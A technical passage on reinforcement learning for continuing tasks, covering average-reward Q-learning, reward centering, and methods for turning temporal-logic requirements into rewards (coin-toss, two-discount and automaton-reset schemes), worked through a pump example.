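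All estimates start at zero, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The first fast step earns 1 and leaves the pump ready, so δ = 1, Q(ready, fast) rises to 0.1 and R̄ rises to 0.05. On the second fast step, δ = 1 − 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.95, so Q(ready, fast) rises to 0.195 and R̄ to 0.0975. If the pump kept running fast without failing, R̄ would approach 1 and the updates would shrink toward zero. When the pump breaks, each step spent waiting for repair earns 0 and has δ = −R̄, which lowers both the value of the broken state and the estimated reward rate.

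With enough experience of both modes, R̄ settles at 0.5, and steady is worth exactly 1 unit more than fast in the ready state. A fast step gains half a unit by avoiding a rest, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a repair. The repair takes 3,000 steps and loses half a unit per step, so the expected loss is 1.5 units. If repairs took fewer than 1,000 steps on average, fast would be the better mode.

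The algorithm updates R̄ with δ instead of keeping a running average of the rewards. An exploring agent sometimes takes actions with lower estimated values, so a running average would measure the reward from its exploratory behaviour rather than from the policy it is learning.

Wan, Naik and Sutton prove that R̄ converges to the best reward rate, and the policy to one that achieves it, under five conditions:

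1. The MDP is communicating.
2. The differential values of the best solution are unique, apart from adding the same constant to all of them.
3. The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
4. The agent updates every pair of state and action infinitely often.
5. It doesn't update some pairs vastly more often than others, in the sense that the ratio of the highest update frequency to the lowest stays finite.

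In tests, Differential Q-learning managed a queue for ten servers, where customers offer rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and the agent accepts or rejects each one. The reward rate typically began near 2.2, which is what accepting everyone earns, and levelled off around 2.6. The best possible rate was close to 2.7, and the agent was still exploring on 10% of steps. An older method, RVI Q-learning, did equally well with a good setting, but it estimates the reward rate from a reference that the user has to choose, such as the value of one state and action. It learned slowly when the agent rarely visited the reference. Differential Q-learning needs no reference and worked well over a wide range of settings.

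### Which systems can the agent learn from?

The first condition, that the agent can get from any state to any other, excludes many real machines. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, define two related classes:

- A *weakly communicating* MDP may also have states that the system eventually leaves for good whatever the agent does. A pump with a one-time start-up phase is an example.
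- A *unichain* MDP is a weakly communicating one in which every policy ends up in a single group of states, which it keeps revisiting.

The convergence proof has been extended from unichain to weakly communicating MDPs. The extended proof doesn't require unique differential values, because the estimates may converge to a set of solutions. This matters for systems such as a robot that can patrol either of two buildings and move between them. Under the policy "stay in the current building", the robot can settle in either of two groups of states, so the MDP isn't unichain, but it is communicating.

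An MDP is *multichain* if some policy has two or more such groups. The patrol robot is multichain, but this is harmless because it can always change buildings. The original pump is multichain and not weakly communicating. In steady mode it stays in ready and resting, but once broken it stays broken. The best reward rate is 0.5 from ready or resting and 0 from broken. If the agent breaks the pump while learning, R̄ falls towards 0, which is correct for a broken pump but useless for a working one. Algorithms for continuing tasks do not protect against irreversible failures during learning.

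Checking whether an MDP is communicating is easy if the engineer knows which transitions are possible. The MDP is communicating if a policy that picks every action with positive probability can reach every state from any state. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that verifying the unichain property is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, even with a complete model. For a physical system, the engineer in practice needs to check whether anything can happen that nobody can undo.

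### What an average leaves out

Any finite stretch of an infinite run contributes nothing to its average reward. A controller that leaves the pump idle for a million steps and then runs steady forever has a reward rate of 0.5, the same as one that starts at once. Blackwell optimality distinguishes the two controllers, because the 500,000 lost units still count as γ approaches 1.

A controller that repeatedly causes harm can still have the highest reward rate if each instance reduces reward only slightly. Suppose the repair crew needs only 100 steps. A controller that always runs fast then earns 1,000 units every 1,100 steps, for a reward rate of 0.91, and breaks the pump about 900 times in a million steps. To make steady mode better, the engineer has to subtract more than 450 units for each breakdown. Alternatively, the engineer can derive the rewards from a written specification.

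*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* describes a real case of this with Hopper, the one-legged robot. With the original rewards, the robot could maximize its average reward by repeatedly diving forward, falling and being put back on its foot, because diving is faster than hopping. Many of the learned policies had high average reward but low return per episode. The researchers removed a constant bonus and subtracted 500 from the reward for each fall, after which the continuing version of SAC did as well as the episodic one. For three other robots, they used penalties of 50 or 100. Somebody has to choose these penalties, because they can't be derived from the average reward.

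The expected average can also differ from the average in any single run. Suppose the owner can flush the original pump once, before its first use. With probability 0.6 the flush lets the pump deliver on every step forever, and with probability 0.4 it breaks the pump for good. The expected reward rate is 0.6, higher than steady mode's 0.5, but each pump averages either 1 or 0, and the probability of meeting the requirement falls from 1 to 0.6. Someone with a thousand pumps might accept that gamble, but someone whose only pump supplies a hospital probably wouldn't.

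A reward process is *ergodic* if the average along a single endless run equals the average across many runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, explain when this fails, using the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes direct is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

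This is the pump problem again, and long-run average reward handles it correctly, because the direct route earns 0 points per step and the safe route earns 4. Baumann and colleagues argue that average reward fails too, in a different example. An agent starts with 100 units of wealth and bets a fraction of it on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% of the bet on heads and losing 40% on tails. If it bets everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical run shrinks by about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, the median wealth is about 0.5, but the expected wealth is about 13,000 because a few runs end with enormous fortunes.

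Average-reward learning would still recommend betting everything, because it maximizes an expectation over all possible runs instead of growth along a single run. Betting a quarter of the wealth each time would make a typical run grow by about 0.6% per toss. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO also learned losing policies for this game, but learned to win when they transformed the returns before training so that the agent optimized growth along one run. So far, researchers have tried such methods only in fairly simple environments. The problem in the coin-toss game matters most where gains and losses multiply, as in investment. A pump or a robot is more likely to get into trouble by entering a state from which it can't recover.

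### Tests with neural networks

The decomposition of discounted values suggests improving existing algorithms by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward, a simple change called *reward centering*. On the queuing task at γ = 0.999, *Reward Centering* reports that Q-learning's typical values reached about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Performance got worse as γ approached 1 only when rewards weren't centered.

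For the original pump at γ = 0.9999, centering would change the values of steady and fast from 5,000.25 and 4,995.75 to 0.25 and −4.25, which are much easier to tell apart. The broken state would still have a very large negative value, −5,000, because its reward stays below the average forever. Centering also doesn't move the discount threshold, so a perfectly centered learner still chooses fast at γ = 0.99.

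Subtracting the average reward is also unsafe in episodic tasks. If an agent in a maze gets a reward of -1 for each step until it exits, subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so leaving earns no more than staying.

Wan and colleagues tested centering on a larger scale, using the same 15 robot tasks and runs of 1 million steps. The table shows the mean improvement in reward earned during training, relative to a random policy. I calculated the last column from their results, because one task dominates some of the means.

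| Algorithm | All 15 tasks | Without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

SAC's gain of 158% comes almost entirely from a 2,273% gain on Swimmer, where it had learned very little without centering. Performance improved modestly on most of the other tasks and dropped slightly on a few. Centering also made the algorithms insensitive to adding a constant to every reward. Unlike in the smaller experiments, a larger γ still reduced final performance, though much less than without centering, so the discount factor still needs tuning.

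*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) drops discounting altogether. It adapts SAC to the average-reward objective and reports better results than earlier average-reward algorithms on standard benchmarks. That comparison doesn't show whether it beats a well-tuned discounted algorithm with centering.

The theory of average reward is also incomplete. Wan, Yu and Sutton warn that their family of Q-learning methods may lose its convergence guarantees when combined with function approximation. Average reward gives a neural network a well-defined objective in a continuing task, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will find the best policy.

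## Translating temporal logic into reward

Instead of choosing penalties by hand, a designer who has already written the requirement as a formula can try to derive the reward from it, so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues describe the approach that most papers take:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it.
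2. Run the automaton alongside the MDP, as one larger MDP called the product.
3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions, so that a high reward roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Train on the product with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning.

Software can automate the first two steps, and the last is routine. The third is much harder than it looks, and two early published methods got it wrong.

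### The product and its rewards

A state of the product is a pair, made up of a state of the machine and a state of the automaton. On each step the machine moves as before, while the automaton reads the step's label and follows the matching transition. The pump has three states and its automaton has two (*working* and *dead*), but only four of the six pairs can occur:

| Product state | Action | Next state | Accepting? |
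|---|---|---|---|
| ready, *working* | steady | resting, *working* | yes |
| ready, *working* | fast | ready, *working* (0.999) or broken, *working* (0.001) | yes |
| resting, *working* | wait | ready, *working* | no |
| broken, *working* | none | broken, *dead* | no |
| broken, *dead* | none | broken, *dead* | no |

Training on the product doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities. A small program reads the labels, updates the automaton's state and passes it to the learner along with the environment's state. The automaton's state also serves as memory, so a robot that has to alternate between rooms A and B can turn left or right in the same corridor depending on which room it visited last.

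A reward machine works in the same way, but its transitions carry numbers instead of acceptance marks. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each observation, and a rule that gives the reward. For example, a reward machine can give a patrol robot a reward of 1 each time it completes a round of four rooms, which a reward based only on the robot's current position could not do. In the product of a reward machine and an MDP, the reward depends only on the current transition, so Q-learning applies unchanged. The third step of the recipe is therefore to replace the automaton's acceptance marks with suitable numbers.

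### Why end components matter

Choosing those numbers is easier if we know how good policies differ from bad ones in the product. An end component is a set of states and actions in which the agent can stay forever and reach every state from every other. Under any policy, the run settles in some end component with probability 1. Once there, the agent can use each of the component's actions infinitely often.

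An agent that reaches an accepting end component, meaning one that contains an accepting transition, can satisfy the formula with probability 1 from then on. An agent that stays forever in any other end component fails, however many accepting transitions it took before entering. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

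The pump's product has two end components. The accepting one consists of the two states in which the pump is ready or resting, with the actions "steady" and "wait". The other is the broken pump with the automaton in *dead*. Fast mode belongs to neither, because it can take the pump out of the accepting component permanently. An always-fast pump makes about a thousand deliveries before breaking, all of them accepting transitions, but they do not help satisfy the objective.

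A standard graph algorithm can find the accepting end components, but only if the possible transitions are known. A learner in an unknown environment doesn't know them, so the rewards have to guide it to those components.

### Obvious rewards that fail

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues were the first to try this with a learner that doesn't build a model of the environment, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They used a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. Their method picks one pair and gives a fixed negative reward for each transition in B and a fixed positive reward for each transition in G. They stated that it finds a policy that satisfies the formula with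 probability 1 whenever one exists.

Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample with four cells in a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells have the labels g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b, for bad. The agent can rest, or it can "go", which moves it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. The requirement is

(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b

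The agent can easily satisfy the requirement with probability 1 by going once, landing in one of the two good cells, and resting there forever. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and the designer has to pick a pair before training. If the reward is for g₀, resting in the g₁ cell counts as a failure. An agent that lands there does better to go again, because it may return to the start and can then try for g₀.

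With p = 1/2, that second move leads back to the start half the time and into the bad cell the other half. The probability x of ending up in the g₀ cell satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)x, so x = 2/3. The reward for g₁ gives the same result. Whichever pair the designer picks, the policy with the highest reward fails a third of the time at a task that another policy could always complete.

The second flaw can also arise with a single pair. When a formula needs only one pair and B is empty, the method gives a fixed reward for each accepting transition. For the pump, that is the original reward of 1 per delivery, which favours fast mode at γ = 0.99.

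Replacing discounting with average reward fixes this case but not the general problem. Hahn and colleagues give another small grid, where the agent must avoid one cell forever and visit certain others infinitely often, a requirement of the same form as the pump's. One action satisfies it with probability 1. Another succeeds with probability p and otherwise enters the forbidden cell, but success lets the agent collect accepting transitions twice as often. The riskier action has the higher average reward whenever p is above 1/2. At p = 0.6, maximising reward lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.6, just as flushing the pump would.

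*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), by the same six researchers, shows that a sensible-looking reward machine can have this fault too. A robot earns a reward for each round of the four corner rooms of an office, but a live wire blocks the corridor between rooms A and B. The robot can reach B the long way round and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of being permanently disabled. If all the corridors are equally long, a full circuit takes four corridors and the safe route takes six. Over a long horizon, trying the repair earns on average 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2 times as much reward as the safe route, so a robot that maximises expected reward attempts it.

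### No discounted reward machine works everywhere

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine can solve the problem if the reward is discounted and the designer has to choose it without knowing the transition probabilities. This is true even when the objective is only to reach a goal.

Their proof uses an environment with a single choice, at the start. The direct action reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q on each step. Suppose that somebody proposes a reward machine and a discount factor for this environment. The argument goes as follows:

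1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. The direct action always reaches the goal and the slow one never does, so a correct reward must score the direct action higher by some margin m.
2. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t add up to less than m/2.
3. Now make q positive, but so small that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. This barely changes the slow action's score. Also lower p slightly below 1, so that the direct action keeps part of its lead.
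4. The direct action still scores higher, but it now reaches the goal with probability p, which is less than 1. The slow action reaches it with probability 1, because the agent is certain to leave the waiting state eventually.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99. With q = 0.001, the slow action scores 0.09, so the direct action scores higher even if it reaches the goal only one time in ten. Raising γ to 0.9999 lifts the slow action's score to 0.91, but lowering q to 0.00001 brings it back to 0.09. For any γ the designer picks, there is an environment where q is small enough that the direct action scores higher. Extra memory doesn't help, because the proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

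A similar argument works for safety. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every step on which a machine is unbroken, with γ = 0.99. One way of starting the machine has a 0.1 probability of breaking it immediately, but if it survives the start, it never breaks. Another way leaves it with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on every step. The second has the higher expected discounted return, 99.99 against 90, even though it keeps the machine safe forever with probability 0 and the first does so with probability 0.9.

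Delay does not lower an average reward, and one paper that Kazemi and colleagues cite translates ω-regular objectives into average rewards while preserving optimality. Most methods in use instead leave the designer one parameter to adjust, and they use a different kind of automaton.

### Automata that leave a choice to the learner

The two-pair grid was a problem because the designer had to choose a pair in advance. A Büchi automaton has only one set of accepting transitions, so the designer doesn't have to choose a pair. But no deterministic Büchi automaton can check the pendulum requirement, F G up.

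Limit-deterministic Büchi automata can express every ω-regular objective. Such an automaton has a first part with no accepting transitions and a second part that is deterministic and has no way back to the first. The only choice is when to jump from the first part to the second, and to which state. The automaton for F G up is an example, with its choice between waiting and jumping.

The agent receives the jump as an extra action that changes the automaton's state but leaves the pendulum where it is. Jumping amounts to declaring that the pendulum will stay upright from now on, and the agent can't take this back if it jumps too early. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the agent can choose differently in the next episode, which is another benefit of resets.

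Some of these automata understate the probability of satisfying the requirement. Suppose a machine tosses a coin, then produces a's forever after heads and b's forever after tails, and the requirement accepts both outcomes. An automaton that lets the agent wait for the toss before jumping gives the correct satisfaction probability of 1. Another automaton for the same requirement might force the agent to commit to a's or b's before the toss. The agent would then guess wrong half the time, so the highest satisfaction probability in the product would be 1/2.

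Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call automata that avoid this problem "good for MDPs". *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) explains that an automaton is good for MDPs if its choices never prevent the agent from maximising the probability of an accepting run, whatever the MDP. This class includes suitable limit-deterministic automata but is larger. Merging states with standard methods keeps an automaton in the class, so engineers can make the product smaller before training. Hahn and colleagues also found that automata in the class that are not limit-deterministic can make learning considerably easier.

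### A coin toss at every accepting transition

With a suitable automaton, the remaining problem is to stop the reward from favouring frequent accepting transitions over endless ones. The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues does this by adding one state to the product, a sink that the agent can never leave. The method has one parameter, ζ, which is a number slightly below 1:

1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, the training software tosses a biased coin.
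2. With probability 1 − ζ, the agent moves to the sink, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends.
3. With probability ζ, the run continues as if nothing had happened.
4. There are no other rewards and no discounting.

A policy's expected reward is then its probability of ever reaching the sink. Nobody needs to identify the end components or know the transition probabilities, because the coin flip happens in the software rather than in the machine.

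To see why this works, fix a policy that depends only on the current product state. If its run settles in a set of states where it keeps taking accepting transitions, the software tosses the coin infinitely often, and the agent reaches the sink with probability 1. If the run settles where there are no accepting transitions, there are no more tosses. The only error comes from accepting transitions taken before the run settles, because one of them may send the agent to the sink even though the run would have failed in the end. If the policy takes f of these early transitions on average, the error is at most (1 − ζ)f:

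satisfaction probability ≤ probability of reaching the sink ≤ satisfaction probability + (1 − ζ)f

The error shrinks to zero as ζ approaches 1. A finite product has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so a positive gap separates the best satisfaction probability from the next best. Once ζ is close enough to 1 that every policy's error is smaller than this gap, a policy with the highest reward also has the highest satisfaction probability.

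For the pump, always steady delivers forever, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 at any ζ. Always fast reaches the sink with probability x, where x = (1 − ζ) + 0.999ζx, which gives

x = (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.999ζ)

| ζ | Always steady | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.09 |
| True satisfaction probability | 1 | 0 |

The always-fast policy takes 1,000 accepting transitions on average before the pump breaks, so at ζ = 0.9999 the bound on its error is 0.1, close to the actual error of 0.09. The ranking is correct at every ζ, even where the always-fast policy's score is far too high. This holds whenever some policy can satisfy the requirement with probability 1, since a policy that can end in failure always scores below 1.

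### When correct values are too close to tell apart

Even if a reward ranks policies correctly, a learner may not find that ranking. Hahn and colleagues tested this with a model called "deferred", which has two chains of states and one decision. Action a leads along a chain full of accepting transitions to a part of the model that has none. Action b leads along a chain with no accepting transitions to an accepting end component. Action a therefore satisfies the objective with probability 0, and action b with probability 1.

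They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at different values of ζ, averaging five runs for each. At low values, the agent nearly always reached the sink before leaving the first chain. On a chain with 20 accepting transitions, for instance, this happens with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, or 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5. The learner therefore rated both actions equally and chose between them at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimate for a fell until the software treated the estimates for a and b as different, and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for a reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

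The method chooses at random between equally good actions by design. Suppose the pump had an "idle" action that does nothing for one step. Without discounting, idling once does not reduce the value, so idle and steady both have a value of exactly 1. A controller that always chose idle would never deliver, but one that picked between the two at random would deliver infinitely often with probability 1.

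The same rule is dangerous when two values are nearly equal. Q-learning compares the value of one fast step followed by the best possible behaviour with the value of one steady step, rather than comparing always fast with always steady. For the pump, these values are 1 − 0.001ζ and 1, so they differ by at most 0.001 whatever the choice of ζ. By default, the software treated probabilities as equal if they differed by less than 0.01. With that setting, it would choose between fast and steady at random, and the pump would break with probability 1. To set a small enough tolerance, the engineer again has to know roughly how rare the failures are.

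The method did well on small problems. The first version of the paper lists 21 models with up to 122 states, and a model checker with full knowledge of each model confirmed the probability that Q-learning had computed. In a later, longer list, the learned policy for one model fell 0.01 short of the best. Hahn and colleagues attribute the gap to the many policies with almost the same value.

A larger ζ also makes the reward rarer. At ζ = 0.9999, the always-steady pump takes 20,000 steps on average to earn its single reward, and a 200-step episode has a 1% chance of containing one. Rewards this rare are a much more serious problem for a neural network than for a table of values.

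### Two discount factors instead of a coin

Bozkurt and colleagues replace the coin toss with a smaller payment that the agent receives every time. Their method uses two discount factors, γ_B and γ, with γ_B the smaller of the two:

- An accepting step pays 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards shrink by the factor γ_B.
- Any other step pays nothing, and all later rewards shrink by the factor γ.

If γ were 1, a run with infinitely many accepting steps would score (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, no matter how far apart those steps were. A run with only k accepting steps would score 1 − γ_B^k, which is the chance that at least one of k coin tosses succeeds when ζ = γ_B. The two methods are therefore closely related, but the agent now receives the expected value of each toss instead of a rare reward.

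In the pump example, if both discount factors are 0.99, the always-steady policy scores 0.50 and the always-fast policy scores 0.91. These are the discounted values of 50.3 and 91.0 divided by 100. Raising γ to 0.99999 while keeping γ_B at 0.99 lifts the steady policy to 0.999 and leaves the fast policy at 0.91, because the fast policy has no resting steps. With both factors at 0.99, discounting penalises the steady policy for each rest. Having a second factor allows γ to be raised separately, which almost removes that penalty.

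Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each policy's score converges to its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that γ approaches 1 fast enough for (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to shrink to 0. They also prove that for each environment there is a threshold above which the policy with the highest score has the highest satisfaction probability.

They tested the method with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 on two grid tasks, using 100,000 episodes of Q-learning. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. In the first task, it had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of slipping into an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took a longer route that avoided this risk.

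In the second task, which had no end, a robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it woke the baby. The formula combined six conditions, its automaton had 47 states, and the product had 940 states. The learned policy followed the required routine, going to the charger when the baby was asleep and to the adult when the baby was awake.

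### What goes wrong when γ is exactly 1

Because γ should be as close to 1 as possible, several later papers allowed it to equal 1. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that this can make the values ambiguous. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which requires each state's value to equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a broken pump, with no reward and no discounting, the equation becomes

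V(broken) = V(broken)

Every number satisfies this. The true value is 0, but if a learner's table starts with 1 in every entry, the entry for the broken pump stays at 1. Breaking the pump then appears harmless, and fast mode gets a value of 1, the same as steady. If the table starts at 2, breaking the pump looks better than running it. Bozkurt and colleagues had given the same warning about learning without discounting, and it also applies to the coin-toss method.

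Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct values are the equation's only solution if γ is below 1, or if γ = 1 and every state in a rejecting component has value 0. A rejecting component here is a set of states that the policy never leaves and where it never takes an accepting transition. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) extends the analysis to algorithms that repeatedly recompute all the values, and shows that the condition continues to hold after every update.

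In a table, the condition for the pump is easy to satisfy by starting every entry at 0, since a broken pump never receives a reward that could change its value. This isn't guaranteed to work with a neural network, because an update for a working pump can also shift the estimate for a broken one, and there is no discounting to shrink that estimate back toward 0.

### Rewarding output as well

All these methods maximise only the satisfaction probability, regardless of how often the pump delivers. Hahn and colleagues' 2023 paper combines logical and reward objectives in an ω-regular reward machine, whose transitions carry both acceptance marks and rewards. The agent first maximises its satisfaction probability, then looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that achieve the maximum.

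There may be no best policy of this kind. Suppose an agent can choose between a, which gives a reward of 1, and b, which gives none, and must choose b infinitely often. Whatever it does, it could get slightly more reward by delaying the first b. The paper therefore accepts policies that come as close to the highest reward as the designer likes.

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent collects ordinary rewards, and each step has a small chance of moving it to the second, where the only reward comes from the coin-toss method. Giving this second reward a large weight stops the agent from sacrificing satisfaction for early ordinary rewards. In the office with the live wire, Q-learning with this method found the policy that patrols forever and avoids the wire. Training on the product, which had 876 states, took 350,000 episodes and just under three minutes.

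However, the discounted reward only influences the early part of the run, because the final controller follows the first phase's policy for a fixed number of steps and then switches to one chosen only to satisfy the formula. An engineer who cares about output in later years still has to write a limit on pauses into the formula.

### How these methods fit with the impossibility proof

Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine is right in every environment, yet the coin-toss and two-discount methods are proven to find the best policy. These results are compatible because the impossibility proof fixes the reward before the environment, whereas the other proofs start from a fixed environment and show that some ζ or γ is large enough for it. Alur and colleagues point out that this threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, and that in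 practice people pick a large default.

The default can be too small. The table compares the pump's usual failure rate with a rate of one in a million, and Steady is the right choice at both.

| Reward | Always steady | Always fast, fails 1 in 1,000 | Always fast, fails 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per delivery, γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.99 |
| Coin toss, ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.9999 |
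| Coin toss, ζ = 0.9999 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 | 0.9990 | 0.910 | 0.9999 |

With the settings Bozkurt and colleagues used, the two-discount method picks the right mode for the usual pump and the wrong one for the more reliable pump. Whatever γ_B is, the steady mode scores higher only if γ is greater than one minus the failure rate, which is the same threshold as for ordinary discounting. The method's advantage is that γ can be very close to 1 without making the values enormous.

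The coin toss ranks the two policies correctly in every row because steady mode is certain to succeed. If steady mode might fail, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose that switching to steady mode for the first time breaks the pump with probability 0.2 before it delivers anything. Switching to steady is still the best policy, with a satisfaction probability of 0.8, and it scores 0.8 at any ζ. But if fast mode fails once in a thousand steps, always fast scores 0.91 at ζ = 0.99 and ranks first. Switching to steady ranks first only when ζ exceeds about 0.996, or about 0.999996 if fast mode fails once in a million steps.

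A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward can still fail the objective. In the table, always choosing fast on the more reliable pump comes within 0.0001 of the best coin-toss score at ζ = 0.99, yet it is certain to fail. Alur and colleagues prove that some translations from safety objectives to discounted reward can't rule this problem out in every environment. If a translation takes at most one step of the real system at a time, it can't guarantee that a policy that nearly maximises the reward also nearly maximises safety. They left open whether some translation of LTL could at least preserve the best policy without depending on the transition probabilities.

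An engineer with some knowledge of the machine can still use the error bound to choose ζ. If no policy takes more than 1,000 accepting transitions on average before its run settles, then at ζ = 0.9999 the policy with the highest coin-toss score has a satisfaction probability within 0.1 of the best. Like the recurrence time T, this average is hard to know in advance, and for the pump it again depends mainly on the failure rate.

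## Learning from one unbroken run with average reward

The coin-toss and two-discount methods both train in episodes, and each new episode resets both the pump and the automaton to their starting states. A machine that can recover from every mistake doesn't need to be reset, but its learner may still need the automaton to restart. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues showed how to restart only the automaton, so that the agent can learn from a single run. Their 2026 paper extends the method to more systems and to a second objective.

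### Where the way back disappears

Suppose a robot can walk freely between a room labelled a and a corridor without that label. The requirement is (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a), so the robot must eventually stay in the room forever or stay in the corridor forever. The automaton for this formula waits until the robot commits to either "a from now on" or "no a from now on", and it has no transition from one commitment to the other.

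Kazemi and colleagues use this formula to show that the product may not be communicating even when the environment is. If the robot commits to the room and then steps into the corridor, it can walk back, but the automaton can't undo the commitment.

The robot guessed wrong, but it hasn't violated the requirement, and no finite prefix of a run could. In episodic training it could guess again in the next episode, but in one unbroken run it would receive no more reward and could never find out how good the other commitment was.

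The same thing happens to the pump if a crew can repair it. Suppose repairs take 100 steps on average and fast mode still fails once in a thousand steps. The requirement is F (G ¬broken ∧ G F deliver), meaning that breakdowns eventually stop and deliveries never do. Its automaton has three states, *waiting*, *committed* and *dead*. The table follows one run, with the reset that Kazemi and colleagues add:

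| What happens | Automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits to "no more breakdowns" | *waiting* to *committed* | 0 |
| The pump delivers in fast mode | stays in *committed* | 1 per unit |
| The pump breaks | *committed* to *dead* | 0 |
| The crew repairs the pump and it delivers again | stays in *dead* | 0 |
| The agent resets the automaton | *dead* to *waiting* | c, a penalty |
| The agent commits again and runs steady | *committed* from then on | 1 per unit |

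Without the reset, the run would stay in the fourth row forever, and the agent would learn nothing from the working pump.

### Resetting the automaton but not the plant

The construction is a reward machine with the same states as the automaton. It gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for every other ordinary transition. It also adds an action, available everywhere, that returns the automaton to its starting state with a negative reward c. This action changes only the learner's memory, so a broken pump stays broken until the crew arrives.

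If the environment is communicating, so is the new product. To get from any product state to any other, the agent can:

1. Bring the machine back to its own starting state, which is possible because the environment is communicating. The automaton may end up in any state along the way.
2. Reset the automaton, so that both are in their starting states.
3. Go from there to the desired product state. This is possible because the product only includes states that a run can reach from the start.

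Differential Q-learning, the average-reward algorithm from earlier, can then learn on the product from one run.

One of the algorithm's original conditions, that the differential values be unique, still fails in the robot example. Staying in the room and staying in the corridor both earn the best average of 1, and switching between them incurs a penalty in either direction. The differential values in the room can therefore shift relative to those in the corridor without violating the equations. The later convergence proof by Wan, Yu and Sutton doesn't need uniqueness.

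Kazemi and colleagues also speed up learning with "hard resets". If the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept, such as *dead*, the software immediately resets the automaton and gives the agent the penalty. The agent then doesn't have to learn by trial and error that waiting there is useless.

Some requirements don't need resets. For example, a single automaton state is enough to check G F deliver, so the product has the same states as the pump. Requirements like F G a are harder because the agent has to commit at some point to keeping a true for the rest of the run.

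### How large the penalty has to be

If the penalty for failure is small, an agent can earn more reward by failing and resetting repeatedly. In the earlier example of a pump with 100-step repairs, always fast ranks above always steady unless the penalty for each breakdown exceeds about 450 units. With c = −1, the agent would therefore keep breaking the pump forever and violate the requirement with probability 1.

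Kazemi and colleagues prove that a low enough c always works. They compare policies that pick one fixed action in each product state:

1. A policy that resets only finitely often has an average of at least 0, because all the other rewards are 0 or 1.
2. A policy that resets on a fraction f of its steps in the long run earns at most fc + (1 − f). Let f_min be a lower bound on this fraction for all policies that keep resetting. If c is below −1/f_min, every such policy has a negative average, so the best policy must eventually stop resetting.
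3. If the best average is positive, the best policy takes accepting transitions infinitely often wherever its run settles. If some part of the product had a lower average, the agent could leave it for a better one, since the product is communicating.
4. The automaton therefore accepts the part of the run after the last reset.

If the best average is 0, no policy can satisfy the requirement and the choice doesn't matter.

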